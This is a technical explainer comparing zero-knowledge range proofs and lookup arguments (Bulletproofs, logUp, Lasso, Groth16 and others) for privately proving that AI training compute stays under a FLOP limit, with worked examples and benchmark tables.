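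An 84-bit total takes six 16-bit limbs, so the limit check needs six column equations, 96 bit checks for the margin and five more for the carries. The total needs its own bit checks if the circuit hasn't already made them.

Summing many readings still takes little computation. The low limbs of 1,024 readings add up to less than 2^26, so the circuit can add them all at once and handle a single carry of up to 10 bits. About 32,000 readings would overflow a 31-bit field, so the circuit would have to add the readings from a fleet that large in groups.

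A single element of a 64-bit field can hold a limit of 10^25 FLOP if the parties count in units of 10^9 FLOP. But it can't safely hold a raw 64-bit reading, because the field's prime is slightly below 2^64 and some values therefore have two valid 64-bit forms. A designer should split each raw reading into two 32-bit limbs.

### Bit decomposition with polynomials

Circuits for general computation do more than a range proof needs. In 2020, Dan Boneh, Ben Fisch, Ariel Gabizon and Zac Williamson applied the tools behind many SNARKs directly to a range. Their method, called BFGW, uses a *polynomial commitment*. The prover commits to a polynomial, the verifier picks a point, and the prover reveals the polynomial's value there with a short proof that the value is correct. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2020) describes the steps.

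The prover first encodes the bits as a running value. It starts with the highest bit, and at each step doubles the value and adds the next bit. For 11, which is 1011 in binary, the running values are 1, 2, 5 and 11.

It then finds a polynomial g that takes these values at the n-th roots of unity, the powers of a number ω for which ω^n = 1. Modulo 17, ω can be 4 when n = 4, since the powers of 4 are 1, 4, 16 and 13, and then 1 again.

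| X | 1 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running value, g(X) | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| g(X) − 2·g(4X) | 1 | 1 | 0 | not used |

The polynomial is g(X) = 9 + 11X + 6X² + 2X³. For example, g(4) = 277, which is 5 modulo 17. Multiplying X by ω moves to the next column, so subtracting twice the next running value from the current one recovers each bit.

The verifier already has a commitment to a polynomial f with f(1) equal to the hidden number. The number is in range if three conditions hold:

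1. The last running value is the hidden number, so g(1) = f(1).
2. The first running value, g(ω^(n−1)), is 0 or 1.
3. At every other root of unity, g(X) − 2·g(ωX) is 0 or 1.

The prover turns each condition into a polynomial that has to be zero at all n roots:

w1(X) = (g(X) − f(X)) · (X^n − 1)/(X − 1)

w2(X) = g(X) · (1 − g(X)) · (X^n − 1)/(X − ω^(n−1))

w3(X) = (g(X) − 2·g(ωX)) · (1 − g(X) + 2·g(ωX)) · (X − ω^(n−1))

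The last factor in each line is zero at the points where the check doesn't apply. For example, (X^n − 1)/(X − 1) is zero at every nth root of unity except 1, so w1 is zero at all n roots exactly when g(1) = f(1).

Suppose the margin is −1, which is 16 modulo 17. A cheating prover's best attempt with four bits is to use running values of 1, 3 and 7 and then jump to 16. The last "bit" would be 16 − 2 × 7 = 2, so w3 would not be zero at X = 1.

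A polynomial is zero at all n roots exactly when X^n − 1 divides it. The verifier sends a random challenge c, and the prover divides w1 + c·w2 + c²·w3 by X^n − 1 and commits to the quotient, q. The verifier then picks a random point ρ and checks that w1 + c·w2 + c²·w3 = q·(X^n − 1) at X = ρ. If the division leaves a remainder, the two sides of this equation can agree at only about 3n of the around 2^254 possible points, or roughly 200 points for a 64-bit range.

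The check needs g(ρ) and g(ωρ), which the prover reveals. The prover adds randomness to g beforehand so that these two values reveal nothing about the hidden number. The prover can't reveal f(ρ), because f may be a constant equal to the hidden number. Instead, the verifier combines the commitments to f and q into one, and the prover reveals only the combined polynomial's value at ρ.

The verifier's work hardly depends on the width of the range. With KZG, the most common polynomial commitment, the verifier computes two exponentiations and six pairings (a pairing is an operation on certain elliptic curves that can check a multiplication between hidden exponents). The proof is the same size for a 64-bit margin as for a 128-bit one, but the prover's work grows with the number of bits, n. KZG also needs a trusted setup.

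According to Decentralized Thoughts, if the hidden number is in a Pedersen commitment, the prover may have to show separately that the polynomial commitment contains the same number. Christ and colleagues point out that one version of KZG avoids this because its commitment to f is a Pedersen commitment. A verifier could then multiply the chips' commitments, compute the commitment to the margin, and use it directly, as long as the chips use a curve that supports pairings.

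### Range proofs for a whole list of readings

Polynomial commitments save the most space when there are many readings, since one commitment can hold them all. In the aggregated Bulletproof for 1,024 counters, the separate commitments took up 25 times as much space as the proof. A polynomial can instead encode the readings as its values at successive roots of unity, and its commitment is only one group element.

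*DeKART* (Tomescu, Boneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a range proof for a list of committed readings. The prover makes one polynomial for each bit position, whose values are that bit of each reading. For readings of 2 and 3, the polynomial for the lowest bit has values 0 and 1, and the one for the next bit has values 1 and 1. The prover then shows that every value is 0 or 1 and that the weighted sum of the polynomials matches the committed readings. Each polynomial also has a random value at an extra point, which hides the readings when the prover reveals values at the verifier's random point.

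The proof has one commitment per bit position, so its size depends on the width of the readings but not on how many there are. Tomescu and colleagues compared it with aggregated Bulletproofs for 64-bit numbers. Their method works best when the number of readings is one less than a power of two, so the counts differ slightly.

| Method and number of readings | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
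|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, 2 | 19.6 ms | 2.4 ms | 736 bytes |
| DeKART, 1 | 21.0 ms | 4.3 ms | 5,488 bytes |
| Bulletproofs, 1,024 | 8,576 ms | 650 ms | 1,312 bytes |
| DeKART, 1,023 | 321 ms | 4.3 ms | 5,488 bytes |
| Bulletproofs, 2,048 | 17,469 ms | 1,308 ms | 1,376 bytes |
| DeKART, 2,047 | 620 ms | 4.5 ms | 5,488 bytes |

DeKART has no advantage for a single total. For about 1,000 readings, it proves 27 times faster and verifies 152 times faster than Bulletproofs. Its proof is four times larger, but the proof and commitments together are about 5.5 kilobytes, compared with 34 for Bulletproofs. If proving time keeps growing at the same rate, proving would take about 40 seconds instead of 19 minutes for a fleet of 100,000 chips.

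Larger digits would shrink the proof. In base 16, a 64-bit reading has 16 digits instead of 64 bits, which reduces the proof to 1,648 bytes. The authors estimate that proving would take about 16 times as long. They also expect verification to be four times faster, but their measurements suggest a smaller gain. Proofs with 16 digits took about 3.2 milliseconds to verify, only a quarter less than proofs with 64, because the pairings take the same time either way.

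The prover spends much of its time on fast Fourier transforms, which convert a polynomial between its values and its coefficients. A write-up of an implementation, *DekartProof*, reports that they take 41% of the prover's time for 1,023 readings of 64 bits and 56% for 131,071. In the paper *DekartProof*, Boneh, Datta and colleagues (2025) avoid these transforms by using polynomials in many variables, where each variable appears only to the first power.

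*A Succinct Range Proof for Polynomial-based Vector Commitment* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes the separate commitment for each bit position. Its scheme, MissileProof, writes the readings as a grid with one row per reading. For readings of 15 and 6, the rows are (1, 2, 4, 8) and (0, 2, 4, 0). Each entry must be 0 or its column's power of two, and each row must add up to its reading. One polynomial in two variables holds the whole grid, so the proof is 0.81 kilobytes and takes 8.7 milliseconds to verify at every length the researchers tested, from 64 to 16,384 readings.

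Proving is slow, however, taking 421 seconds for 16,384 readings of 64 bits. Gao and colleagues needed 191 seconds with a PLONK-style scheme that, like DeKART, has one polynomial per bit position. That is about 12 milliseconds per reading, compared with 0.3 milliseconds in the DeKART benchmark, so code and hardware probably matter as much here as the choice of scheme. Gao and colleagues also report 334 seconds for verifying Bulletproofs, about 14 times what the measurements by Bünz and colleagues imply.

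*Rarus* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the proof size and verification time constant but uses larger digits to reduce the prover's work. It reports a 20-fold speed-up over both MissileProof and Bulletproofs for 16,384 readings of 64 bits. Rarus also handles ranges that don't end at a power of two, so a verifier could give each chip an exact cap without computing a margin.

These proofs show that each reading is in range, but a limit on the total also requires a proof about the sum. Gao and colleagues faced the same problem in a demonstration blockchain, where no balance may be negative and the balances must add up to a known amount. They combined range proofs with a separate proof of the sum. A developer would do the same but keep the sum hidden, and then prove that the margin between the sum and the limit is in range.

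### When a general circuit makes sense

A developer who only has to prove that one committed margin is in range has little reason to write a circuit. A Bulletproof for this is 672 bytes, and the verifier doesn't have to audit a circuit for mistakes like the unconstrained comparators. Christ and colleagues found general SNARKs slower than purpose-built range proofs, but they recommend considering a SNARK when a larger system already uses it for another purpose. General SNARKs also have the practical advantage of well-tested libraries.

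With a Bulletproof, the verifier has to check each chip's signature on its commitment, and so sees how many chips there are and which ones reported. A SNARK can check the signatures inside its circuit, so the verifier learns only that enough approved chips signed. The number of constraints depends heavily on the signature scheme. Schemes designed for circuits take a few thousand per signature, while some common ones take more than a million.

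Merging the logs in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG design requires picking the larger of two counts, which Pedersen commitments don't allow but a circuit does. A comparator in the circuit returns c = 1 if a is less than b and c = 0 otherwise, so the larger count is a + c · (b − a). For 96-bit counts, this takes about 100 constraints per accelerator. The same proof could then add up the merged log and compare the total with the limit without revealing the log.

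Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving every training step in a circuit. If a developer already does this, an exact check against a 10^25 limit adds only 85 constraints in a large field. Their proposal uses a public counter. Hiding it would require opening a commitment at each step, which would add about 240 constraints per step with Poseidon.

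## How do lookup arguments check a range?

A lookup argument proves that every value in a hidden list appears in a public table. To check a range, the prover splits the number into limbs of b bits and shows that each limb appears in the table 0, 1, 2, …, 2^b − 1. It also shows that the limbs, multiplied by their place values, add up to the number. With 16-bit limbs, a 64-bit margin takes four lookups instead of 64 checks of single bits.

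Every digit-based range proof checks that each digit is permitted and that the digits together represent the number. Christ and colleagues call these checks digit validity and representativeness. Representativeness is a weighted sum, which is easy to check in any base. Digit validity becomes harder to check as digits get wider, because the equation for a 16-bit limb would have 65,536 factors. A lookup argument checks digit validity without that equation.

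The examples below use the limbs (2, 0, 2) and the table {0, 1, 2, 3}. In base 4, these limbs represent 2 + 0 · 4 + 2 · 16 = 34.

### Plookup: sorting the limbs into the table

Ariel Gabizon and Zac Williamson, who also worked on BFGW, developed Plookup in 2020, a year after they and Oana Ciobotaru introduced PLONK (Pearson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022), in *PlonKup*, give this history). The prover merges the limbs and the table into one sorted list:

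0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3.

The neighbouring pairs in this list are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 3). Three, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), are the neighbouring pairs of the table. The other three are the limbs, each paired with itself. The pairs always split this way when every limb is in the table, because sorting puts each limb next to an equal value.

If the last limb were 5 instead of 2, the list would need a pair (5, 5) but no pair that joins 5 to another number. No such list exists, because any list that contains both 5s and other numbers has a 5 next to another number somewhere.

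To compare the pairs, the verifier picks random numbers α and β, and the prover turns each pair (a, b) into α + a + β·b. The product of these values over the sorted list's pairs must equal their product over the table's pairs and the doubled limbs. With α = 1 and β = 10, both products are 4,224,594.

Weft's sorting method uses much the same idea, but on whole readings instead of limbs. Plookup's drawback is that the prover has to commit to the sorted list, which is as long as the limbs and the table together.

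### logUp: counting with fractions

The prover can avoid sorting by counting how often each table entry occurs. In the example, 0 occurs once and 2 occurs twice, so the counts are (1, 0, 2, 0). One way to check them is to compare two products:

(X + 2) · X · (X + 2) = X^1 · (X + 1)^0 · (X + 2)^2 · (X + 3)^0.

Arya, a lookup argument from 2018, handles the counts as exponents in this way. But raising a number to a hidden power takes many constraints. Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, takes the logarithm of both sides and then the derivative, which turns each factor into a fraction and each exponent into a numerator. The result is the identity behind logUp:

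1/(X + a_1) + 1/(X + a_2) + … = m_1/(X + t_1) + m_2/(X + t_2) + …

Here the a's are the limbs, the t's are the table entries, and m_j is the number of times t_j occurs among the limbs. For the example, it becomes

1/(X + 2) + 1/X + 1/(X + 2) = 1/X + 0/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2) + 0/(X + 3).

The protocol checks this at one random point:

1. The prover commits to the limbs and the counts.
2. The verifier sends a random X.
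3. The prover commits to the value of each fraction.
4. The verifier checks that every fraction has the right value and that the two sums are equal.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the verifier picks X = 4. Then 1/6 is 17, because 6 · 17 = 102 ≡ 1, and 1/4 is 76, because 4 · 76 = 304 ≡ 1. The fractions for the limbs add up to 17 + 76 + 17 = 110 ≡ 9, and the fractions for the table add up to the same value, 76 + 2 · 17 = 110 ≡ 9. A circuit can't divide, but it can check a fraction by multiplying it by its denominator, as in 6 · 17 ≡ 1.

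If the limbs are (2, 0, 5), the left side contains 1/(X + 5), and no choice of counts produces that term on the right. But a prover who knew in advance that X would be 4 could cheat. The left side equals 37 at X = 4, and the false counts (1, 0, 69, 0) make the right side 37 too. At X = 5, the left side is 100 and the same counts make the right side 62. The prover therefore has to commit to the counts before it learns X.

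The counts have to stay hidden too. For a single number, they would reveal which limbs it contains, though not their order.

### logUp compared with Plookup

logUp saves the most when a circuit looks up several columns in the same table. For 64-bit readings with 16-bit limbs, there are four columns, one for each limb position. If the table is as long as a column, Plookup's sorted list fills five more columns, while logUp needs only one, for the counts. Both methods also need some helper columns for the intermediate products or sums.

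Haböck estimates from operation counts that logUp is about 1.5 times as fast as Plookup for one column, about 3 times as fast for five columns, and about 4 times as fast for 20. The estimates apply to provers that commit with elliptic curves, and Haböck did not time complete implementations.

*SoK: Lookup Table Arguments* (Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, 2026) reports that S-two and SP1, two leading systems for proving that a program ran correctly, use logUp. RISC Zero, a third such system, used Plookup but planned to switch. Starknet's documentation for S-two explains logUp using a 4-bit range check as an example.

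### Why small fields need care

logUp requires the number of lookups to be smaller than the field's *characteristic*, which is the number of 1s that add up to 0. When a circuit calculates modulo a prime p, the characteristic is p.

For example, a prover working modulo 7 could use the false limb 5 seven times. The seven fractions would add up to 7/(X + 5), which is 0 because 7 ≡ 0. The prover could set every count to 0, and the two sides would match even though 5 is not in the table.

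No developer will reach this limit in a field with 2^254 elements, but a large fleet could reach it in a small field. Polygon's documentation describes a small field called BabyBear, whose prime is 2^31 − 2^27 + 1, or about 2.01 billion. The fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 readings each has a billion readings, which make 4 billion 16-bit limbs, so a single logUp sum over all of them would be unsafe. The developer can split the readings into two or more groups, each with its own counts and sum.

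Small fields also give a cheating prover a better chance of getting an X at which false limbs pass. With 1,024 readings and a 16-bit table, the identity contains 4,096 + 65,536 fractions, and false limbs can pass at up to 69,631 values of X. In BabyBear, that is a chance of up to about 1 in 29,000. A prover using the Fiat–Shamir transform could keep changing its commitments until the hash gave it one of those values.

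The usual solution is to pick X from an *extension field*, whose elements are short lists of numbers from the small field with their own rule for multiplication. Lists of four BabyBear numbers give about 2^124 possible values of X. This doesn't raise the limit on the number of lookups, because an extension field has the same characteristic as the small field inside it, so 2,013,265,921 copies of 1/(X + 5) still add up to 0.

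Some newer proof systems use binary fields, which have characteristic 2. In these fields, two copies of the same out-of-range limb cancel, so the basic version of logUp can't check ranges.

### Splitting an 84-bit total into limbs

An exact total under a limit of 10^25 FLOP needs 84 bits, which split into five 16-bit limbs and one 4-bit limb. A total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP splits as follows.

| Place value | 1 | 2^16 | 2^32 | 2^48 | 2^64 | 2^80 |
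|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb | 0 | 33,792 | 13,238 | 28,475 | 20,232 | 3 |

Each of the first five limbs needs one lookup. The last limb has to be below 16, but a lookup in the 16-bit table shows only that it is below 65,536. *Decomposition*, a page of documentation for the Halo2 proof system, solves this with a second lookup in the same table. The prover multiplies the short limb by 2^12, or 4,096, and looks up the result:

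- For the limb 3, the result is 12,288, which is in the table.
- For 15, the largest permitted limb, it is 61,440, which is also in the table.
- For 16, it is 65,536, one more than the largest entry.

The circuit needs both lookups because, with only the second, a prover could use a large number that wraps around to a small one when multiplied. For example, doubling 51 modulo 101 gives 1, so 51 would pass as a one-bit limb. The first lookup prevents this by ensuring that the limb is below 2^16. Multiplying it by 2^12 then gives a result below 2^28, which is too small to wrap around even in BabyBear.

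The total therefore takes seven lookups instead of 84 bit checks, and the margin takes another seven. Code from Espresso Systems, a blockchain company, handles the short limb differently, looking up the full-width limbs and checking the leftover bits with a separate gate. A designer could also avoid a short limb by choosing 12-bit limbs. Since 84 is 7 × 12, the total would still take seven lookups, and the table would have only 4,096 rows.

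In a large field, a limit check can often skip the extra lookup. If the top limb of the margin is allowed 16 bits, the proof shows that the margin is below 2^96 instead of 2^84. A total slightly above the limit still fails, because its negative margin wraps around to a number of about 254 bits. The exact width matters more when a circuit packs several numbers into one field element, since 254 bits can hold three 84-bit totals but only two 96-bit totals.

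### How many readings make a table worthwhile?

The table itself takes up rows in the proof, so lookups pay off only when there are enough readings to share it. Checking m readings of 64 bits takes about

- 64m rows with bit checks,
- 8m + 256 rows with 8-bit limbs, and
- 4m + 65,536 rows with 16-bit limbs.

| Readings | Bit checks | 8-bit table | 16-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 264 | 65,540 |
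| 5 | 320 | 296 | 65,556 |
| 1,024 | 65,536 | 8,448 | 69,632 |
| 100,000 | 6,400,000 | 800,256 | 465,536 |

The 8-bit table beats bit checks when there are at least 5 readings. The 16-bit table beats bit checks only above about 1,090 readings, and it beats the 8-bit table only above 16,320.

These counts are rough because a lookup and a bit check take different amounts of work. In logUp, the prover commits to a fraction for each lookup as well as the limb itself, and the fractions look like random field elements. With elliptic-curve commitments, committing to a random element takes about ten times as much work as committing to a small number, according to *Unlocking the lookup singularity with Lasso* (Setty, Thaler and Wahby). If committing to a bit or a limb takes 1 unit of work and committing to a fraction takes 10, a 64-bit reading takes 64 units as bits, 44 as 16-bit limbs and 88 as 8-bit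 limbs, not counting the table.

Haböck's protocol reduces this work by letting several fractions share one helper value, which holds their sum. With one helper per reading, the total falls to 14 units for four 16-bit limbs and 18 for eight 8-bit limbs. However, the equations that check the helpers have a higher degree, which slows another part of the prover's work. The bit checks also take more work than the 64-unit figure includes, since each bit adds a constraint as well as a commitment. Finding the break-even point therefore requires a benchmark on the chosen proof system.

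Lookups also don't reduce the work of opening commitments. For 1,024 readings in separate Poseidon commitments, replacing the bit checks with an 8-bit table would reduce the combined count for opening and range checks by only about 18%. If all the readings are in one packed commitment, the table would more than halve that count.

Hafezi and colleagues warn in general that one range proof may not justify the overhead of a lookup argument. This applies to a single compute total unless the circuit already has a suitable table for other purposes. If a developer proved every training step, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the circuit would probably already contain range tables, and an exact check on the running total would add only seven lookups per step. The proof system also has to support lookups. PLONK-style systems can include them directly, but Groth16 must be modified so that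 it can share a commitment with a separate lookup argument.

### cq: paying for the table in advance

In Plookup and logUp, the prover works through the whole table for every proof. *cq* (Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon, 2022) requires processing the table once, and the prover's work afterwards depends only on the number of lookups.

The name stands for "cached quotients". The method starts from the logUp identity. If the table is much longer than the list of limbs, most counts in that identity are zero. In the example, only the fractions for 0 and 2 are nonzero. Preprocessing prepares a piece of the proof for each table row. The prover then multiplies the piece for each row it used by the right number and adds the results. For a table of N rows and n lookups, preprocessing takes on the order of N · log N steps and each proof takes on the order of n · log n.

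With cq, the break-even count no longer includes the table's 65,536 rows. Preprocessing a 16-bit table takes roughly a million group operations, or minutes at most on a server, and every later proof can reuse the result. A developer could then prove that a single margin fits in 64 bits with four lookups and no work on the unused rows.

Larger tables would reduce lookups further, but they soon become impractical. A 32-bit table would halve the lookups for a 64-bit reading from four to two. Hafezi and colleagues estimate that preprocessing it would take about 2^37 group operations, or days on a high-performance server. The table would also need a trusted setup with one element for each of its 2^32 rows. Setty and colleagues noted that the largest setups at the time supported fewer than 2^30 rows. For compute totals, saving two lookups per reading would hardly justify a new setup.

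### Lasso: tables that nobody writes down

A range table is so regular that the verifier doesn't need to store it. Lasso, by Setty and colleagues, uses this regularity to look up a whole 64-bit or 128-bit number in a table far too large to write down.

A lookup argument can check a 64-bit range by splitting the large table into small ones. Each entry in the 64-bit range table is the sum of four 16-bit entries, each multiplied by its place value, so one lookup in the large table becomes four lookups in tables of 65,536 rows. This is the same limb decomposition as before, but the lookup argument does it instead of the circuit.

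The verifier saves work on the small tables too. At the end of the protocol, it needs the value of the table's polynomial at a random point. If the rows of the table {0, 1, 2, 3} are numbered in binary, with x0 as the low bit and x1 as the high bit, the polynomial is x0 + 2·x1. It gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four rows, and the verifier can compute it at any other point with one multiplication and one addition. For a 16-bit table, the polynomial has 16 terms, so the verifier can evaluate it without reading the table's 65,536 entries.

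To prove the lookups, the prover treats each small table as a memory and keeps a record of the reads. For each one, it commits to the row it read, the value it found, and the number of earlier reads of that row. It also commits to the final number of reads for every row. With m lookups into a table of N entries, split into c small tables, this comes to

3·c·m + c·N^(1/c)

committed numbers. For 1,024 readings of 64 bits, splitting into four tables of 65,536 rows gives 274,432 numbers, while splitting into eight tables of 256 rows gives 26,624. For 100,000 readings, four tables are better, with about 1.5 million numbers compared with 2.4 million for eight.

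These counts are higher than those for logUp, but every number is small. Lasso has no random-looking fractions, so on an elliptic curve, committing to each number takes about a tenth as much computation as committing to a fraction. Lasso therefore suits provers that check millions of values, such as those for general programs. For a few thousand compute readings, the difference would probably be too small to matter.

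### Advances since 2025

The main successor to Lasso is Shout, which Setty and Thaler introduced in 2025. Hafezi and colleagues group both with methods that treat a lookup as a matrix multiplication. Each lookup becomes a row with a single 1, which marks the table entry it reads. For the limbs (2, 0, 2), the rows are

| | Entry 0 | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First limb, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
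| Second limb, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third limb, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each row by the table entries and adding the products gives back 2, 0 and 2. The prover has to show that the multiplication is correct and that every row has exactly one 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix is large, but committing to the zeros on an elliptic curve takes almost no computation. In Hafezi and colleagues' comparison, Shout's proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of lookups, and Lasso's grows with the square of that logarithm.

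Other recent work makes existing methods usable in more proof systems. μ-seek (2025), a version of cq, works with polynomials in many variables, which many of the fastest provers use. Other researchers have adapted Lasso to binary fields, where the basic logUp identity fails. Hafezi and colleagues extended logUp, cq and Lasso to *projective* lookups, which check only chosen entries of a committed list. A compute proof would need this if one commitment held chip identities, times and readings, since only the readings have to be in range.

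Large tables without regular structure are still difficult for lookup arguments. A 2025 method can preprocess them using only hash functions, but it is so inefficient that it is mostly of theoretical interest. Hafezi and colleagues list matching cq's speed without its special elliptic curves as an open problem. Neither problem affects proofs about compute limits, because range tables are regular and 16-bit ones are small.

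### Setup and privacy

Whether a lookup argument needs a trusted setup depends on its commitment scheme. The sorted list in Plookup and the fractions in logUp work with any suitable polynomial commitment. They need a trusted setup with KZG, but the setup is transparent with hash-based commitments, which S-two, SP1 and RISC Zero use. Lasso works with any commitment scheme for polynomials in many variables, including transparent ones. The fast version of cq depends on KZG, so it needs a trusted setup.

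Two states that didn't trust each other's ceremony could therefore still use logUp or Lasso. They would lose cq's preprocessing, but with a 16-bit table this adds only 65,536 rows to the prover's work for each proof.

A lookup argument doesn't always keep the total private. Many designers publish their lookup arguments without zero knowledge and leave it as an extension. The original descriptions of cq and Lasso are examples, according to Hafezi and colleagues, although zero-knowledge versions of both now exist. A developer who used an original version could leak information about the total while proving that it was under the limit. The proof would be just as convincing, so the regulator wouldn't notice the leak, and the developer has to check for zero knowledge itself.

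### Bulletproofs++

The fraction identity also works outside SNARKs. *Bulletproofs++* (Eagen, Kanjalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses it to shorten Bulletproofs. Its preprint predates Haböck's paper, and Haböck acknowledges that the key idea is the same.

Bulletproofs++ writes a 64-bit margin as 16 digits in base 16 instead of 64 bits, and shows that each digit is in the table 0 to 15. The exchange follows the logUp steps:

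1. The developer commits to the digits and to the number of times each value from 1 to 15 occurs. The count for 0 follows from the others, because there are 16 digits in total.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge α.
3. The developer commits to the fraction 1/(α + d) for each digit d.
4. The developer proves that the fractions are correct, that they add up to the table's side of the identity, and that the digits represent the margin.

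Base 16 suits a 64-bit number because it keeps the number of digits close to the number of counts. Base 256 would need only 8 digits but 255 counts, while base 4 would need 32 digits and 3 counts. The condition on the characteristic applies here too, but any realistic number of digits meets it because the group has around 2^256 elements.

Bulletproofs++ also replaces the original inner-product argument, which folds two lists in every round, with a proof about one list multiplied by itself. The verifier then has about half as many fixed elements to combine.

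The resulting proof for a 64-bit range is 416 bytes (13 elements of 32 bytes each), compared with 576 for Bulletproofs+ and 672 for Bulletproofs. On the elliptic curve that bitcoin uses, *Bulletproofs++* reports that proving is about 5 times faster and verification about 3 times faster than with Bulletproofs. For 32 aggregated proofs, the speedups rise to about 9.5 and 5.5 times, partly because all the digits share one table.

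A 64-bit Bulletproofs++ proof took about 4 milliseconds to make and 0.9 milliseconds to verify on one thread of a laptop processor. A Bulletproofs+ library took about 3 times as long to prove and 2.2 times as long to verify, even though it used a faster curve. The advantage over the original Bulletproofs depends on the code. The specially optimised Bulletproofs benchmark that Christ and colleagues quote has almost the same verification time as Bulletproofs++.

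Switching to Bulletproofs++ would be simple for a developer because it uses the same Pedersen commitments as Bulletproofs. Chips could keep signing their readings in the same way, and the verifier could still compute the commitment to the margin. Bulletproofs++ also keeps the transparent setup and batch verification, and its soundness still depends on the discrete logarithm assumption. If each of a billion readings needed its own proof, the proofs would take up 416 gigabytes, compared with 576 for Bulletproofs+, and one thread running at the laptop's speed would take about 46 days to make them.

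## Which construction is smallest, cheapest to verify and free of trusted setup?

No construction is best on all three counts. For a 64-bit margin, Groth16 gives the smallest proof but needs a trusted setup. Hash chains take by far the least computation to verify, but they need an honest party to make the commitment. Bulletproofs need neither a trusted setup nor an honest committer, but their proofs are a few hundred bytes larger than Groth16's. In 2024, Christ and colleagues listed as an open problem finding a practical range proof with a transparent setup and a size that doesn't depend on the width of the range.

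### Sizes and times for a 64-bit range

Christ and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks on one server with a 24-core AMD EPYC 7443P processor and reported the median of 100 runs. They took most of the proof sizes from the papers that introduced the constructions.

| Construction | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove | Software and machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 675 bytes | 2.51 ms | 11.96 ms | Rust, AMD server |
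| BFGW with KZG | 576 bytes | 5.68 ms | 12.57 ms | Rust, AMD server |
| Groth16, Pedersen commitment | 192 bytes | 4 ms | 33.57 ms | Circom and rapidsnark, AMD server |
| Groth16, Poseidon commitment | 192 bytes | 4 ms | 34.46 ms | Circom and rapidsnark, AMD server |
| Sharp (sums of squares) | 389 bytes | 0.75 ms | 1.17 ms | libsecp256k1, MacBook Pro |
| HashWires (hash chains), base 16 | 263 bytes | 0.002 ms | 0.061 ms | Rust, AMD server |
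| HashWires, base 256 | 199 bytes | 0.01 ms | 0.194 ms | Rust, AMD server |

The Sharp times come from Sharp's own paper and were measured with a heavily optimised library on a laptop with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i7, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. Code and hardware make a large difference. In the optimised benchmark that Christ and colleagues quote, Bulletproofs took 0.94 milliseconds to verify, 2.7 times faster than in their own benchmark. That gap is wider than the one between Bulletproofs and either BFGW or Groth16 in the table.

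The Groth16 rows also combine sizes and times from different sources. The 192-byte size is for the elliptic curve BLS12-381, on which a proof has two elements of 48 bytes and one of 96. The times come from software whose default curve is BN254, on which a proof would take only 128 bytes. BLS12-381 uses larger numbers, so proofs on it would probably take somewhat longer to make and check.

Christ and colleagues write that Groth16 is roughly ten times slower than specialised range proofs for both proving and verifying, but their table shows a smaller difference. Groth16 takes about three times as long as Bulletproofs to prove and 1.6 times as long to verify, and it verifies faster than BFGW.

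### Why Groth16 takes the same time for 32 and 64 bits

Shortening the range from 64 to 32 bits nearly halves verification time for Bulletproofs. Groth16 verification time hardly changes from 4 milliseconds because the verifier checks one equation about three group elements, whatever the size of the circuit.

Narrowing the range from 64 bits to 32 reduces proving time only from 34.46 to 34.23 milliseconds with Poseidon, and from 33.57 to 31.18 with Pedersen. The range check is a small part of the circuit. By the constraint counts in the section on SNARKs, the Poseidon circuit shrinks from about 305 constraints to 273, and the Pedersen circuit from about 1,265 to 1,137. The prover pads each circuit to the next power of two before it runs its Fourier transforms, so the padded size is the same for both widths, 512 with Poseidon and 2,048 with Pedersen. Loading the proving key and starting the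 program also take the same time for either width.

A regulator who wanted an exact 84-bit count of FLOP could therefore have it at almost no extra cost with Groth16.

### Other benchmarks

*SwiftRange* (Wang, Chau and Liu) compares four range proofs that have transparent setups and are based on discrete logarithms. The sizes below are in bytes.

| Range | Flashproofs | Bulletproofs | Bulletproofs+ | SwiftRange |
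|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 385 | 482 | 386 | 353 |
| 32 bits | 738 | 610 | 514 | 610 |
| 64 bits | 994 | 674 | 578 | 738 |
| 128 bits | 1,444 | 739 | 643 | 867 |

SwiftRange takes half as much work to verify as Bulletproofs, but its proofs are 64 bytes larger for a 64-bit range. Bulletproofs++ proofs are 416 bytes, smaller than those of the other four constructions.

The ranking changes for larger computations. *Evaluating the Efficiency of zk-SNARK, zk-STARK, and Bulletproof in Real-World Scenarios* (2024) compared general proof systems on the calculation of a hash. Bulletproofs were the slowest to prove and verify, and hash-based proofs (STARKs) were the fastest and the largest. A Bulletproof's verification time grows linearly with the size of the computation, which matters far more for a hash than for a single margin. Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues (2024), in *zk-Bench*, warn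 that researchers often make performance claims about proof systems in isolation and leave out details needed to assess them. A regulator who cared about a twofold difference in performance would therefore have to run its own test.

### Hash-based proofs and the proximity gaps results

A lookup argument changes how the prover checks digits, but proof size depends mainly on the commitment scheme. Systems such as S-two and SP1, which use hash-based commitments for their lookups, have far larger proofs than Bulletproofs++. The Ethereum Foundation wants hash-based proofs of the Ethereum blockchain's computations to be at most 300 kilobytes by the end of 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*.

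A compute total is a much smaller statement, but even a small hash-based proof takes tens of kilobytes. Suppose a circuit has 1,024 rows. The prover treats a column of the circuit as a polynomial and evaluates it at 4,096 points, four times as many as are needed to determine it. These values form a Reed–Solomon codeword, and the code's *rate*, ρ, is 1/4. The prover hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends the 12 neighbouring hashes along the path to the commitment, which total 384 bytes.

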